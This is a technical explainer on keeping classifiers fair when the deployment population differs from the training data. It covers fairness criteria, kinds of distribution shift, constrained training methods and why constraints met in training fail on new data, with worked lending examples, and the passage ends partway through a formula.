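# Fairness of models tested on a different distribution from their training data: constrained optimisation, covariate shift and unknown sensitive attributes

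## What does it mean for a model to be fair on a new population?

Algorithmic fairness is a field of machine learning that studies how the errors and benefits of automated decisions are distributed across groups of people. Much of its work concerns binary classifiers, which sort cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will default. A developer fits a classifier to past cases with known outcomes, and can require during fitting that some measure of treatment be equal for groups such as men and women. That equality holds for the people in those past cases, but it may fail when a bank applies the same classifier to different people, for example after opening branches in another region or during a recession.

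Three variables describe each applicant. X is the recorded features, such as income and past defaults. A is the sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, that defines the groups. Y is the label, or true outcome, which is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. The classifier's prediction is Ŷ, and Ŷ = 1 means approval. The source is the distribution that the training data come from, and the target is the distribution on which the lender uses or tests the model. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) points out that most methods for making classifiers fair assume that source and target are the same.

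Some classifiers take both X and A as inputs, and others take only X. Leaving A out does not make a classifier fair, because the remaining features together can often predict A. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features redundant encodings.

### Three criteria and a numerical limit

Group fairness compares a rate across groups. (Other schools ask that similar individuals receive similar decisions, or that the worst-served group do as well as possible.) Three criteria dominate the literature. For any two groups a and b:

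- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=b)
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ=1 | A=a, Y=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=b, Y=1)
- Equalised odds: P(Ŷ=1 | A=a, Y=y) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=b, Y=y), for both y=0 and y=1

In lending, demographic parity means that the bank approves the same share of each group. Equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval (the true positive rate) whatever their group. Equalised odds also requires that people who would default have the same chance of approval (the false positive rate) whatever their group.

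Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds, the two criteria that condition on Y, because they saw two flaws in demographic parity. A bank can satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. And if repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor (Ŷ = Y for everybody), which equalised odds always permits. But criteria that condition on Y depend on the quality of the labels. Barrainkua and colleagues note that equal opportunity and equalised odds assume the labels are unbiased, and this is a strong assumption where past discrimination has shaped the recorded outcomes.

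Exact equality is rare, so the developer sets a limit ε on the fairness gap, the difference between the two sides of the equation. Training methods impose this limit as a constraint, often by adding a penalty for violating it, weighted by an adjustable Lagrange multiplier. Papers differ in the scale they use for the gap. Barrainkua and colleagues compare two groups at a time, and for equalised odds they require the gap to stay below ε for each value of Y. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) adds up the gaps over every ordered pair of groups, and for equalised odds over both values of Y as well. A ten-percentage-point difference in approval rates between two groups is 0.1 on the first scale and 0.2 on the second.

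The best-known numerical limit, the 80% or four-fifths rule, comes from US employment practice. The EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, has it in guidelines that date from 1978: if a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group, the agency will generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact. With a as the most-selected group, the rule asks that

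P(Ŷ=1 | A=b) / P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) ≥ 0.8

The 80% rule is a relaxed form of demographic parity that compares the ratio of two groups' approval rates. Approval rates of 50% and 40% just pass because their ratio is 0.8, although they differ by ten points. Rates of 5% and 3% differ by only two points but fail because their ratio is 0.6.

The rule's official standing weakened in 2026. In a June 9 opinion, the Justice Department called the guidelines unlawful and unconstitutional, and the OPM, which sets federal personnel rules, then removed its references to them. In July, National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines, with a final rule projected for November and an effective date in January 2027. Rescission would not end liability for practices with a disparate impact, because that liability is set by statute.

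### Four kinds of change

Researchers classify changes between source and target by what stays fixed, because a developer can carry over only knowledge about the fixed part.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X, A) differs between source and target, but the distribution of the label given those inputs, P(Y | X, A), is the same in both. For example, a recession may leave a bank with fewer high-income applicants, while an applicant with a given income and history still repays as often as before. Under prior-probability shift, which many papers call label shift, the frequency of each label P(Y) changes and P(X | Y, A) stays fixed. In the bank's case, fewer applicants would repay than last year, but repayers and defaulters would each have the same spread of incomes and histories as before. This assumption is more natural in medicine, where a disease can become more common without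 altering its symptoms.

Demographic shift is a change in the group shares P(A). In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) model it by changing one group's share while holding P(X, Y | A), the distribution of the data within each group, constant. For example, a bank might enter a city where half of the applicants belong to group B, compared with a tenth in its current market, while the applicants in each group resemble its existing customers from that group.

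Finally, the label rule P(Y | X, A) can change, which is called concept shift. For example, a rise in interest rates can make an applicant with the same record less likely to repay. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that using a predictor in a decision process can also change how outcomes depend on features, even when the distribution of the features stays the same.

These kinds of shift are idealisations, and most shifts in real settings combine several of them, according to Barrainkua and colleagues. The distinctions matter, though, because which fairness criterion still holds after a shift depends on which conditional probability the shift leaves unchanged.

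### A lender with two bands

A fair model can become unfair without changing. For example, a lender sorts applicants into a "high" and a "low" credit band and approves everyone in the high band and nobody else. In both groups, in every place and year, 80% of high-band applicants and 40% of low-band applicants would repay.

In the source population, half of each group is in the high band. Among 1,000 applicants from group B, 400 of the 500 in the high band would repay, as would 200 of the 500 in the low band. The lender approves the 400 repayers in the high band out of 600 in total, so the true positive rate is 400/600, or 0.667. The approval rate is 50%. Group A has identical figures, and the model satisfies all three criteria exactly.

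Group A is unchanged in the target population, but only 20% of group B is in the high band. Out of 1,000 applicants from group B, the 200 in the high band include 160 repayers and the 800 in the low band include 320. The lender therefore approves 160 of the group's 480 repayers. Group B's true positive rate falls to 0.333 and its approval rate to 20%, while group A's remain at 0.667 and 50%. Group B's false positive rate also falls, from 0.25 to about 0.08, because the lender approves only 40 of the group's 520 would-be defaulters. The lender's decisions now violate all three criteria, and the ratio of approval rates is 0.4, half the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.8.

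Retraining for accuracy would not help, even with perfect new data. A classifier that uses only the band makes the fewest errors by approving applicants in bands where the chance of repayment exceeds one half. That is the high band in both the source and the target, so retraining would produce the same model. Some would say that this model is fair, since it treats any two applicants in the same band alike. But it now rejects two-thirds of the people in group B who would repay, and the group criteria capture this.

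The example is a case of covariate shift, even though group B's overall repayment rate also dropped, from 60% to 48%. A change in P(Y) is therefore not enough to establish prior-probability shift. The definitions in *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a later survey, mention only what changes, P(X) for covariate shift and P(Y) for label shift, so the example would fit both. Adding what must stay fixed to the definitions removes the ambiguity. Prior-probability shift requires P(X | Y, A) to stay fixed, but the share of group B's repayers in the high band fell from two-thirds to one-third, so the example is not prior-probability shift.

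Papers also differ on what stays fixed under covariate shift. Barrainkua and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, fix P(Y | X, A), the distribution of the label given the features and the sensitive attribute. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of two areas, one with fewer female loan applicants, where applicants with the same characteristics, including sex, are equally likely to repay in either area. Other papers fix P(Y | X), the distribution of the label given "the features". The two assumptions are equivalent only if the features include the sensitive attribute or the attribute adds no information about the label beyond what the features provide.

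In the two-band example, group membership adds no information about repayment once the band is known, so both versions of the assumption hold. Suppose instead that the groups are of equal size and that, in both source and target, high-band applicants repay 90% of the time in group A and 70% of the time in group B. In the source, the high band is half A and half B, so its pooled repayment rate is 80%. In the target, most of group B has left the high band, which is now 70% group A, so the pooled rate is 84%. A developer who records groups finds a fixed label rule and a pure covariate shift, while one who does not will conclude that the label rule has changed. A developer without group records can also miss a real change in the label rule, because a rise in repayment in one group and a fall in the other can leave the pooled rate the same.

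### Why fairness fails in use, and what a developer can observe

A changed population is one of three separate reasons why a model that met its fairness constraint in training can violate it in use.

Another is that the training sample was finite. Suppose it has 50 repayers from each group and the true positive rate is 0.667 for both groups in the population. The difference between the two measured rates then has a standard deviation of about 0.09 from chance alone. A developer who adjusts the model until the measured gap is zero may be fitting noise, in which case the gap will reopen on new applicants from the same population. Hardt and colleagues set this problem aside because, they argue, the relevant rates are easy to estimate accurately when A and Y are reasonably balanced. That condition fails when a minority group is small. Similarly, under the EEOC's guidelines, a difference in selection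 rates that exceeds the four-fifths limit may not amount to adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

The remaining reason is that nobody recorded who belongs to which group. All three criteria condition on A, so without it a developer can neither impose the constraint directly nor check whether it holds. Such records may become scarcer in the United States. The National Law Review article lists a separate EEOC proposal, still at an early stage in July 2026, to stop requiring employers to keep records that allow selection procedures to be analysed by race, sex and ethnicity.

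A developer's options depend on the available data. Training a classifier requires labels in the source data, but access to other data varies.

| Source data include | Target data include | Gaps the developer can measure directly on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and groups | Inputs, labels and groups | All three criteria |
| Labels and groups | Inputs and groups | Demographic parity |
| Labels and groups | Inputs and labels | None (overall accuracy only) |
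| Labels and groups | Inputs only | None |
| Labels and groups | Nothing | None |
| Labels only | Inputs and groups | Demographic parity |
| Labels only | Inputs only, or nothing | None |

The developer can check demographic parity without labels by running the model on the target applicants and counting approvals in each group, but computing a true positive rate requires knowing who would have repaid. Rezaei and colleagues study the setting in the table's second row. Lenders in a new market are often in this position, because they receive applications before any loans come due.

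Unlabelled target data also cannot show which kind of shift has occurred. In the two-band example, suppose the lender sees only that 30% of group B's new applicants are in the high band. If the shift is a covariate shift, 52% of group B would repay and its true positive rate is 0.46. If it is a prior-probability shift, two-thirds of repayers and a quarter of defaulters are still in the high band, which fits the observed 30% only if the repayment rate has fallen to 12%. The true positive rate is then still 0.667. Because the applications look identical in both cases, the lender has to assume one kind of shift based on what it knows about the market, or wait for labels.

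### The recurring datasets

Experiments in this field often use the same few public datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and MEPS from the United States. Adult is an extract from 1994 census data, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, with scores from the commercial risk tool of the same name, and the task is to predict reoffending. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) cites COMPAS as a case where false positive and false negative rates differ greatly between races. MEPS, the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, covers households' use of health care, and the usual task is to predict who will use a lot of it.

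ACS Income is a newer counterpart to Adult, built from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Each record includes a state and year, so researchers can train on one real population and test on another. With Adult and COMPAS, they usually create the shift by drawing the source and target samples unevenly. Chen and colleagues used Census Bureau income data of the ACS type to train classifiers on individual states' 2014 data, then applied them to 2018 data. They showed that the gap in demographic parity can grow while accuracy falls.

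## How is a fairness constraint built into training?

The developer writes the fairness criterion as an inequality, then searches for the most accurate model that satisfies it on the source data. That model can still violate the constraint on a new population.

Let θ stand for the model's adjustable parameters and f(x; θ) for the score that the model gives an applicant with features x. The lender approves applicants whose score is above zero. The general problem is

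minimise g₀(θ) subject to gᵢ(θ) ≤ 0, for i = 1, …, m

where g₀ is an expected loss, such as the error rate, and each gᵢ is another expected loss that may not exceed zero. Equal opportunity with a limit of ε needs two inequalities, one for each direction of the gap between groups a and b:

- g₁(θ) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=a, Y=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=b, Y=1) − ε ≤ 0
- g₂(θ) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=b, Y=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=a, Y=1) − ε ≤ 0

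These are expected losses because a true positive rate is an average over people. If p_a is the share of all applicants who belong to group a and would repay, and p_b is the same share for group b, then g₁ is an average over all applicants, minus ε. In that average, an approved applicant who would repay counts as 1/p_a in group a and −1/p_b in group b, and everyone else counts as zero. In practice, the developer replaces the expectation with an average over the training sample.

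Demographic parity and equalised odds take the same form, and so does the four-fifths rule: 0.8 · P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=b) ≤ 0. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, show that this form covers any criterion that compares average predictions over sets of people fixed in advance. The form does not cover predictive parity, which requires approved applicants to repay at the same rate in every group, because the set of approved applicants depends on the classifier.

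### A price on violations

The loss plus the violations, each priced by its Lagrange multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, is the Lagrangian:

L(θ, λ) = g₀(θ) + λ₁g₁(θ) + … + λₘgₘ(θ)

For any given model, the multipliers can be chosen to make L as large as possible. If the model violates a constraint, raising that constraint's multiplier increases L without limit. If the model satisfies every constraint, L is largest when all the multipliers are zero, which leaves g₀. So the model that minimises this largest value of L solves the original problem.

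Training is therefore a game between two players. One fits the model to make L small, and the other raises the multipliers λᵢ of violated constraints and lowers those of constraints satisfied by a margin. A simple way to update the multipliers is to add a small multiple of gᵢ(θ) to each λᵢ after every round, without letting it fall below zero.

The two-band lender shows what can go wrong. Suppose it now trains on the market where half of group A but only a fifth of group B is in the high band. The groups are the same size, and the lender wants their true positive rates to differ by at most 0.1. A classifier that uses only the band has four possible rules.

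| Rule | Error rate | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the high band only | 0.33 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Approve everyone | 0.46 | 1 | 1 |
| Approve nobody | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve the low band only | 0.67 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

Only the constraint that protects group B matters here. While its Lagrange multiplier is below 0.39, the model player's best choice is to approve only the high band. This violates the constraint by 0.233, so the multiplier rises. Above 0.39, the best choice is to approve everyone, which satisfies the constraint with 0.1 to spare, so the multiplier falls. The game therefore keeps switching between these two models and never settles on one.

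The average over the rounds does settle. The multiplier on the fairness constraint rises by 0.233 in some rounds and falls by 0.1 in the others, so the changes cancel out when the model player approves only the high band in 30% of rounds and everyone in 70%. A lender that picks one of these two rules at random for each applicant, with those probabilities, has a gap of exactly 0.1 and an error rate of 0.421, compared with 0.46 for approving everyone, the best single rule within the limit. Game theorists call this random draw a mixed strategy, and the resulting model is a randomised classifier.

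If the loss and the constraints are convex in θ (roughly bowl-shaped), the game can settle on a single model, but with neural networks they are not convex. In *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) give a small example in which no single model is an equilibrium, and they warn that ordinary gradient training may then have no solution to converge to.

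### Fairness through weighted examples

Agarwal and colleagues play this game using any standard learning algorithm that can weight errors on some examples more heavily than on others. They call the method a reduction because it turns one fairness problem into a series of ordinary classification problems.

When the multipliers are fixed, the Lagrangian is a sum over training examples, so each example has a loss for predicting 0 and a loss for predicting 1. In the lender's case, the loss for rejecting a repayer is 1. With a multiplier of 0.39, the loss for approving one is 0.39/p_a = 1.3 in group A and −0.39/p_b = −1.625 in group B. Defaulters keep their usual losses of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The learner therefore treats a repayer from group B as a positive example with weight 2.625, and a repayer from group A as a negative example with weight 0.3. At these multipliers, approving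 the low band gives the same total loss as rejecting it, so the two rules are equally good for the model player.

The full algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Compute the prices from a running score for each constraint. A price is proportional to the exponential of its score, and the prices together cannot exceed a bound B.
2. Convert the prices into costs and call the learner, which returns a classifier.
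3. Average all the classifiers and all the prices so far. Stop if neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by changing its average choice.
4. Otherwise add a multiple of the latest classifier's constraint violations to the scores, and go back to step 1.

The output is a randomised classifier that picks one of the collected classifiers with equal probability for each decision. For demographic parity with |A| groups, the procedure stops after at most 16B² log(2|A|+1)/ν² rounds. This bound grows slowly with the number of groups, but making the tolerance ν ten times smaller multiplies it by a hundred. The guarantee on accuracy and fairness assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error in every round. Learners such as logistic regression may not, because they minimise a smooth approximation of that error.

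Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression and boosted decision trees on Adult, COMPAS, a study of law students' bar exam results and a Dutch census. They held out a random quarter of each dataset for testing, so the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. The method matched or beat earlier ones that reweight or relabel the training data. In most cases it removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The largest relative rise in error was on the Dutch census.

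### Adjusting thresholds after training

Hardt and colleagues leave training unchanged and then set a separate approval threshold on the model's score for each group. If the score is continuous, one fixed threshold per group is enough for equal opportunity, because the developer can move a threshold until the groups' true positive rates match.

Equalised odds is harder to satisfy because a single threshold sets both the true and the false positive rate, and there may be no useful pair of thresholds, one per group, at which both rates match. Satisfying it can therefore require randomness too. The lender uses two thresholds within a group, rejects everyone below the lower one, approves everyone above the upper one, and decides at random in between.

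This approach needs to know each applicant's group at the moment of decision. The reduction needs it only in training. Group information is valuable, though: if the two-band lender could use it, it would approve the high band in both groups and a random 35% of group B's low band, and its error rate would be 0.358 instead of 0.421. (It has to randomise even for equal opportunity, because its score takes only two values.)

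Adjusting thresholds is not guaranteed to find the most accurate fair classifier, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. Hardt and colleagues prove that it does if the score is the true probability of repayment given the features and the group, and that it comes close if the score is close to that probability. In the experiments on held-out source data, threshold adjustment left disparities statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes had a higher error than the reduction at a similar disparity.

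### Rates without gradients

Large models learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Gradient descent can't use an approval rate in this way. A tiny change in the parameters θ shifts every applicant's score slightly but usually moves nobody across the approval threshold, so the rate stays the same and its gradient is zero. The rate changes only in jumps, when an applicant crosses the threshold.

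The common remedy is to replace the 0-or-1 count of an approval with a surrogate loss. For example, the hinge function max(0, 1 + f), where f is the applicant's score, is never below that count and has a slope that training can follow. But it measures the approval rate poorly, because an applicant with a score of 3 counts as four approvals and a rejected applicant with a score of −0.5 counts as half of one. A model can therefore satisfy the constraint on hinge losses while its actual rates are far from the limit the developer meant to set.

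Cotter and colleagues noticed that only one of the players needs a gradient of the constraint. The model player has to know how the violation responds to θ. The multiplier player only has to know how large the violation is, which it can find by counting. They therefore give the players different objectives, which they call proxy-Lagrangians. With g̃ᵢ as the surrogate for gᵢ:

- the model player minimises λ₁g₀(θ) + λ₂g̃₁(θ) + … + λₘ₊₁g̃ₘ(θ)
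- the multiplier player maximises λ₂g₁(θ) + … + λₘ₊₁gₘ(θ)

The multipliers are now shares that add up to one, and λ₁ is the share given to accuracy. The model player uses smooth surrogate losses, while the multipliers respond to the true rates. If a surrogate overestimates a violation, that constraint's multiplier falls once the true rate is within the limit, and the model player is no longer penalised for the overestimate.

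This makes the game harder to solve. With an ordinary Lagrangian, one player's gain is the other's loss. Here the players have different objective functions, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and no efficient method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player would change alone) in such games generally. Cotter and colleagues prove that a weaker condition, which known algorithms can achieve, is enough. The model player must do nearly as well as it could have done with any one fixed model, and the multiplier player must have little to gain from a swapping rule, such as moving to one constraint all the weight that it ever gave to another.

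The result is again a mixture of the models from all the rounds, with each model weighted by λ₁ in its round. Since λ₁ is high when the true constraints hold, the models that satisfied them get more weight. The mixture nearly satisfies the true constraints, but its error is only guaranteed to be close to that of the best model that satisfies the *surrogate* constraints. This accuracy guarantee is no better than if both players had used surrogates, so only experiments can show any further gain. The proof for the gradient-based version also assumes a convex loss and convex surrogates, so it does not cover neural networks.

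### From a hundred models to three

A mixture of hundreds of neural networks is impractical to store and run, so Cotter and colleagues shrink it with a second step. They save T models during training and measure each one's error and true constraint values. They then choose new probabilities p₁, …, p_T that minimise the mixture's average error while keeping its average violation of every constraint within a small tolerance.

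This is a linear program with an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region, and that solution uses at most m + 1 models. A corner in T dimensions needs T conditions that hold with equality. One is that the probabilities add up to one, and at most m are fairness constraints, so at least T − m − 1 must be of the form pₜ = 0. In the two-band example, a single constraint binds and the best mixture has two models.

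Their experiment trained linear models on the Adult dataset with four constraints, one each for women, men, Black people and white people. Each constraint required the group's true positive rate to be at least 95% of the overall rate. The table gives results on held-out source data for the two groups that the unconstrained model served worst.

| Training method | Models | Error | Women's rate, % of overall | Black people's rate, % of overall |
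|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Surrogates for both players | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 126% |
| The same, shrunk | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| The same, shrunk | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Models trained with surrogates for both players satisfied the fairness constraint by a wide margin, but lost accuracy as a result. On this dataset, the shrunk proxy-Lagrangian model was about as accurate as the unconstrained one. However, it met the 95% limit exactly in training, so it lacked the other models' margin for error and missed the limit slightly on the held-out data. A later refinement reduces this problem by setting the multipliers on a second dataset.

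### Is it fair to decide at random?

A randomised classifier can reject an application and later approve the same one, or treat two people with identical records differently. Many would call this unfair regardless of the group rates. People also have a reason to reapply until they succeed.

One reply is that a randomised classifier can do better than any fixed rule within the limit. In the two-band example, the best fixed rule within the limit approves everyone, including the 60% of low-band applicants who would default. But the developer can also keep the group rates without the repeated random draws. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, studied how closely a deterministic classifier can approximate a randomised one. Their main proposal uses a hash function, which turns an applicant's features into a number that looks random but is always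 the same for the same features. If the randomised classifier would approve the applicant with probability 0.7, the deterministic one approves when the number, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at most 0.7.

Hashing makes the decision repeatable but still arbitrary. In *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) judge classifiers by whether similar people get similar decisions. The difference between two people's chances of approval should be at most α times the distance between them, plus a constant β. They prove that hashing can do almost as badly on this test as tossing a coin for each person, even when the original classifier passed it, because a trivial difference in features produces an unrelated hash value.

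They also analyse the simplest alternative, which is to draw one random threshold for everybody. This preserves similar treatment perfectly, but the group rates depend on that one draw. The two-band lender would have to choose one of its two rules permanently, with a 30% chance of a gap of 0.333. Wu and colleagues propose locality-sensitive hashing as a compromise, which usually gives people with similar features the same threshold. It raises α by at most one half and β by a small amount, and keeps the overall rates close to the original. The developer must supply a suitable measure of distance between people, which is often the hardest part.

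The objection also applies in part to fixed classifiers. Any cutoff separates some people who are almost identical, and Wu and colleagues prove that no finite family of deterministic classifiers can avoid this completely. However, a fixed cutoff does treat identical people the same way.

### Training a single usable model

When there are few groups, Agarwal and colleagues can avoid a randomised mixture of classifiers by searching a grid of Lagrange multipliers, which set the penalties for violating the fairness constraints, and keeping the best single classifier. On held-out data, its results were very close to those of the mixture. The grid has one dimension for demographic parity with two groups, but six for equalised odds with four groups, which takes too much computation to search.

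*AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) uses an augmented Lagrangian, an older idea from optimisation. It adds a squared penalty αgᵢ² to the usual term λᵢgᵢ, with a correction so that constraints with ample slack incur no extra penalty. The squared penalty removes the tie that made the two-band game cycle. With α = 3 and a multiplier of zero, the objective is 0.33 + 3 × 0.233² = 0.49 for approving only the high band and 0.46 for approving everyone. The model player therefore approves everyone and has no reason to switch back. This single model has a higher error than the mixture, 0.46 compared with 0.421.

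Boero and colleagues prove that the models from successive rounds approach the best one that satisfies the constraints, so a developer can use the last model without averaging or randomising. The proof requires continuous losses, so it doesn't cover true rates. It also requires near-perfect minimisation in each round, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

In their test on COMPAS, the constraint limited how much a prediction may change when someone's recorded gender or race is altered. The share of predictions that changed with gender fell from 7.6% to 1.5%. The final model was slightly more accurate than the one from an ordinary Lagrangian, although a random mixture of the ordinary Lagrangian's models did about as well. Unlike equal opportunity, this constraint allows unequal true positive rates, because altering the recorded gender leaves all the other features unchanged, including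 those that encode gender indirectly.

The method in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025) also returns one final model. It adds noise during training to protect the privacy of the people in the data, and replaces the true rates with smooth approximations for both players. The developer sets the largest permitted disparity directly. The method handled up to 18 subgroup constraints and gave better trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and privacy than earlier private methods.

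All of these methods allow a margin ε. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) studies the case where the rates must be exactly equal. Developers often replace the equality with two inequalities and a small margin, but this can change the solution in ways that are hard to predict, and a very small margin can make the problem numerically unstable. With an exact equality, the multiplier can be negative as well as positive, so it pushes a group's rate up or down as needed.

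They prove that a dual method, which adjusts the multipliers in this way, can approximate the best solution from a finite sample. The error depends on the model's flexibility, the sample size and the difficulty of the constraints. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the losses are smooth enough, which again excludes true rates, and that the features are so fine-grained that no single profile has positive probability. The two-band lender fails this last condition because everyone in the low band looks the same. If the lender also recorded exact incomes, a flexible fixed rule could approve some low-band applicants and reject others without random draws.

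### Constraints on neural networks in practice

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, found no algorithm with convergence guarantees for the general problem that neural networks pose. Losses and constraints are then neither convex nor smooth, and the algorithm can only estimate them from small batches of data. So the authors compared four algorithms empirically:

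- Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a direction that improves both the loss and the constraints.
- ALM is an augmented Lagrangian method.
- SSL-ALM adds a term to ALM that keeps successive models close together.
- Switching Subgradient reduces the loss when the constraints hold and reduces the violation when they do not.

The data were ACS Income records of 17,917 people in Oklahoma, split at random. The groups were white and non-white people, and the network did not receive race as an input. The constraint limited the difference between the groups' average losses, which are continuous, rather than the difference between their rates. The comparison included ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with and without a fairness penalty. The table shows averages over ten runs. The equalised-odds measure is the average distance of the groups' true and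 false positive rates from their mean, so lower is better.

| Method | Test error | Equalised-odds measure, training | Equalised-odds measure, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, no constraint | 20.9% | 0.124 | 0.155 |
| SGD with a fairness penalty | 21.1% | 0.128 | 0.141 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 0.103 | 0.123 |
| ALM | 24.4% | 0.112 | 0.114 |
| SSL-ALM | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.108 |
| Switching Subgradient | 21.2% | 0.139 | 0.168 |

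SSL-ALM offered the best compromise between fairness and accuracy. It cut the unconstrained model's equalised-odds measure on the test data by 30%, but a large disparity remained. Unlike in the Adult experiment, there was a real loss of accuracy, with error rising by 1.4 percentage points. Judging by the training curves, Switching Subgradient satisfied its constraint best, yet its rates were less equal than the unconstrained model's. Equal average losses evidently do not ensure equal rates, so a constraint chosen for convenience can fail to make a model fairer.

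Kliachkin and colleagues also ran a test on data from Virginia, comparing five groups defined by marital status. SGD with a fixed penalty met every constraint in training but eventually violated one on the test data, and its results depended heavily on the weight of the penalty. Stochastic Ghost, SSL-ALM and Switching Subgradient met the constraints and were less sensitive to their settings.

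## Why do constraints met in training fail on held-out data?

A fairness constraint met in training can fail on new applicants even if the population has not changed. One reason is that fairness usually reduces accuracy, so the most accurate model that meets the constraint tends to have a measured gap exactly at the limit. Sampling error is then about as likely to put the true gap above the limit as below it. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2022), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, prove that under standard conditions the chance that such a constraint also holds in the population approaches one half as the sample grows, though any violations get smaller.

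Searching through many models makes this worse. Suppose a lender has 20 equally accurate models, all with true positive rates of 0.667 in group A and 0.467 in group B, and wants a gap of at most 0.1. With 50 repayers from each group, each model has about a 15% chance of passing by luck. If the sampling errors are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one model passes, and the lender will choose one that does. With 500 repayers from each group, the chance that at least one passes falls to about 1%.

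Training a flexible model means choosing among far more than 20 candidates, so the model can satisfy a constraint by fitting chance patterns in the sample, just as it can fit noisy labels. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in neural networks trained on COMPAS, as the difference between the demographic parity gaps on test and training data. The effect appeared in ordinary training and with all three fairness penalties tested, and was most noticeable with little training data. Some penalties reduced it slightly, while others made it up to twice as large as in ordinary training.

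### Models that memorise

A network that classifies every training example correctly has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds on the training data. A penalty on the training gap is then zero, even if the network treats groups unequally on held-out data. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) call this an "illusion of fairness" in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*. Demographic parity is an exception, because a perfect classifier approves each group at its own repayment rate, so a training gap remains wherever those rates differ.

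Veldanda and colleagues tested MinDiff, a penalty from the TensorFlow software library that pushes the scores of two groups' positive examples closer together. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where only 6% of the blond people were men. MinDiff narrowed the gap between men and women in small networks but did almost nothing in networks large enough to memorise the training images. Measures to prevent memorisation made the large networks fairer than the small ones. Examples are stopping training early and "flooding", which reverses the gradient steps whenever the training loss falls below a set level.

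A model can fail in a similar way by memorising only the examples that include the sensitive attribute. An experiment in *FRAPPE* (2023) used all of the Adult training data to fit the labels but kept the sensitive attribute for only 0.1% of it, a few dozen people. MinDiff soon brought the gap between groups close to zero for those people, while the gap on test data kept growing.

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, report that fairness penalties can make a model less fair. They trained networks to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, and measured how well the networks ranked sick patients above healthy ones, separately for men and women. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between the sexes was 0.002 on the training data, with or without a penalty for equalised odds. On the test data it was 0.047 without the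 penalty and 0.087 with it. But the test set had only 234 images, and on about 45,000 other images that neither network had trained on, the difference was 0.007 in both cases. The penalty probably didn't help, but the evidence that it did harm is weak.

### Why small groups suffer most

The sampling error in a group's rate depends on the number of people used to estimate that rate, not on the size of the whole dataset. If group B makes up 5% of 10,000 applicants and 60% of its members repay, its true positive rate is estimated from 300 people and its false positive rate from 200. A flexible model can also fit the peculiarities of 300 people more easily than those of 6,000.

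Laakom and colleagues derive a theoretical bound for demographic parity that grows with 1/(n₀+2) + 1/(n₁+2), where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups. For a given total, this sum is smallest when the groups are the same size. For equalised odds, the bound depends on the size of the smallest of the four combinations of group and label.

Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, express the cost of a rare group in terms of its share of the population. For demographic parity, they prove that the expected difference between the measured and the true gap is at most

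(1/p₀ + 1/p₁) · √((κ + ln 2) / 2n)

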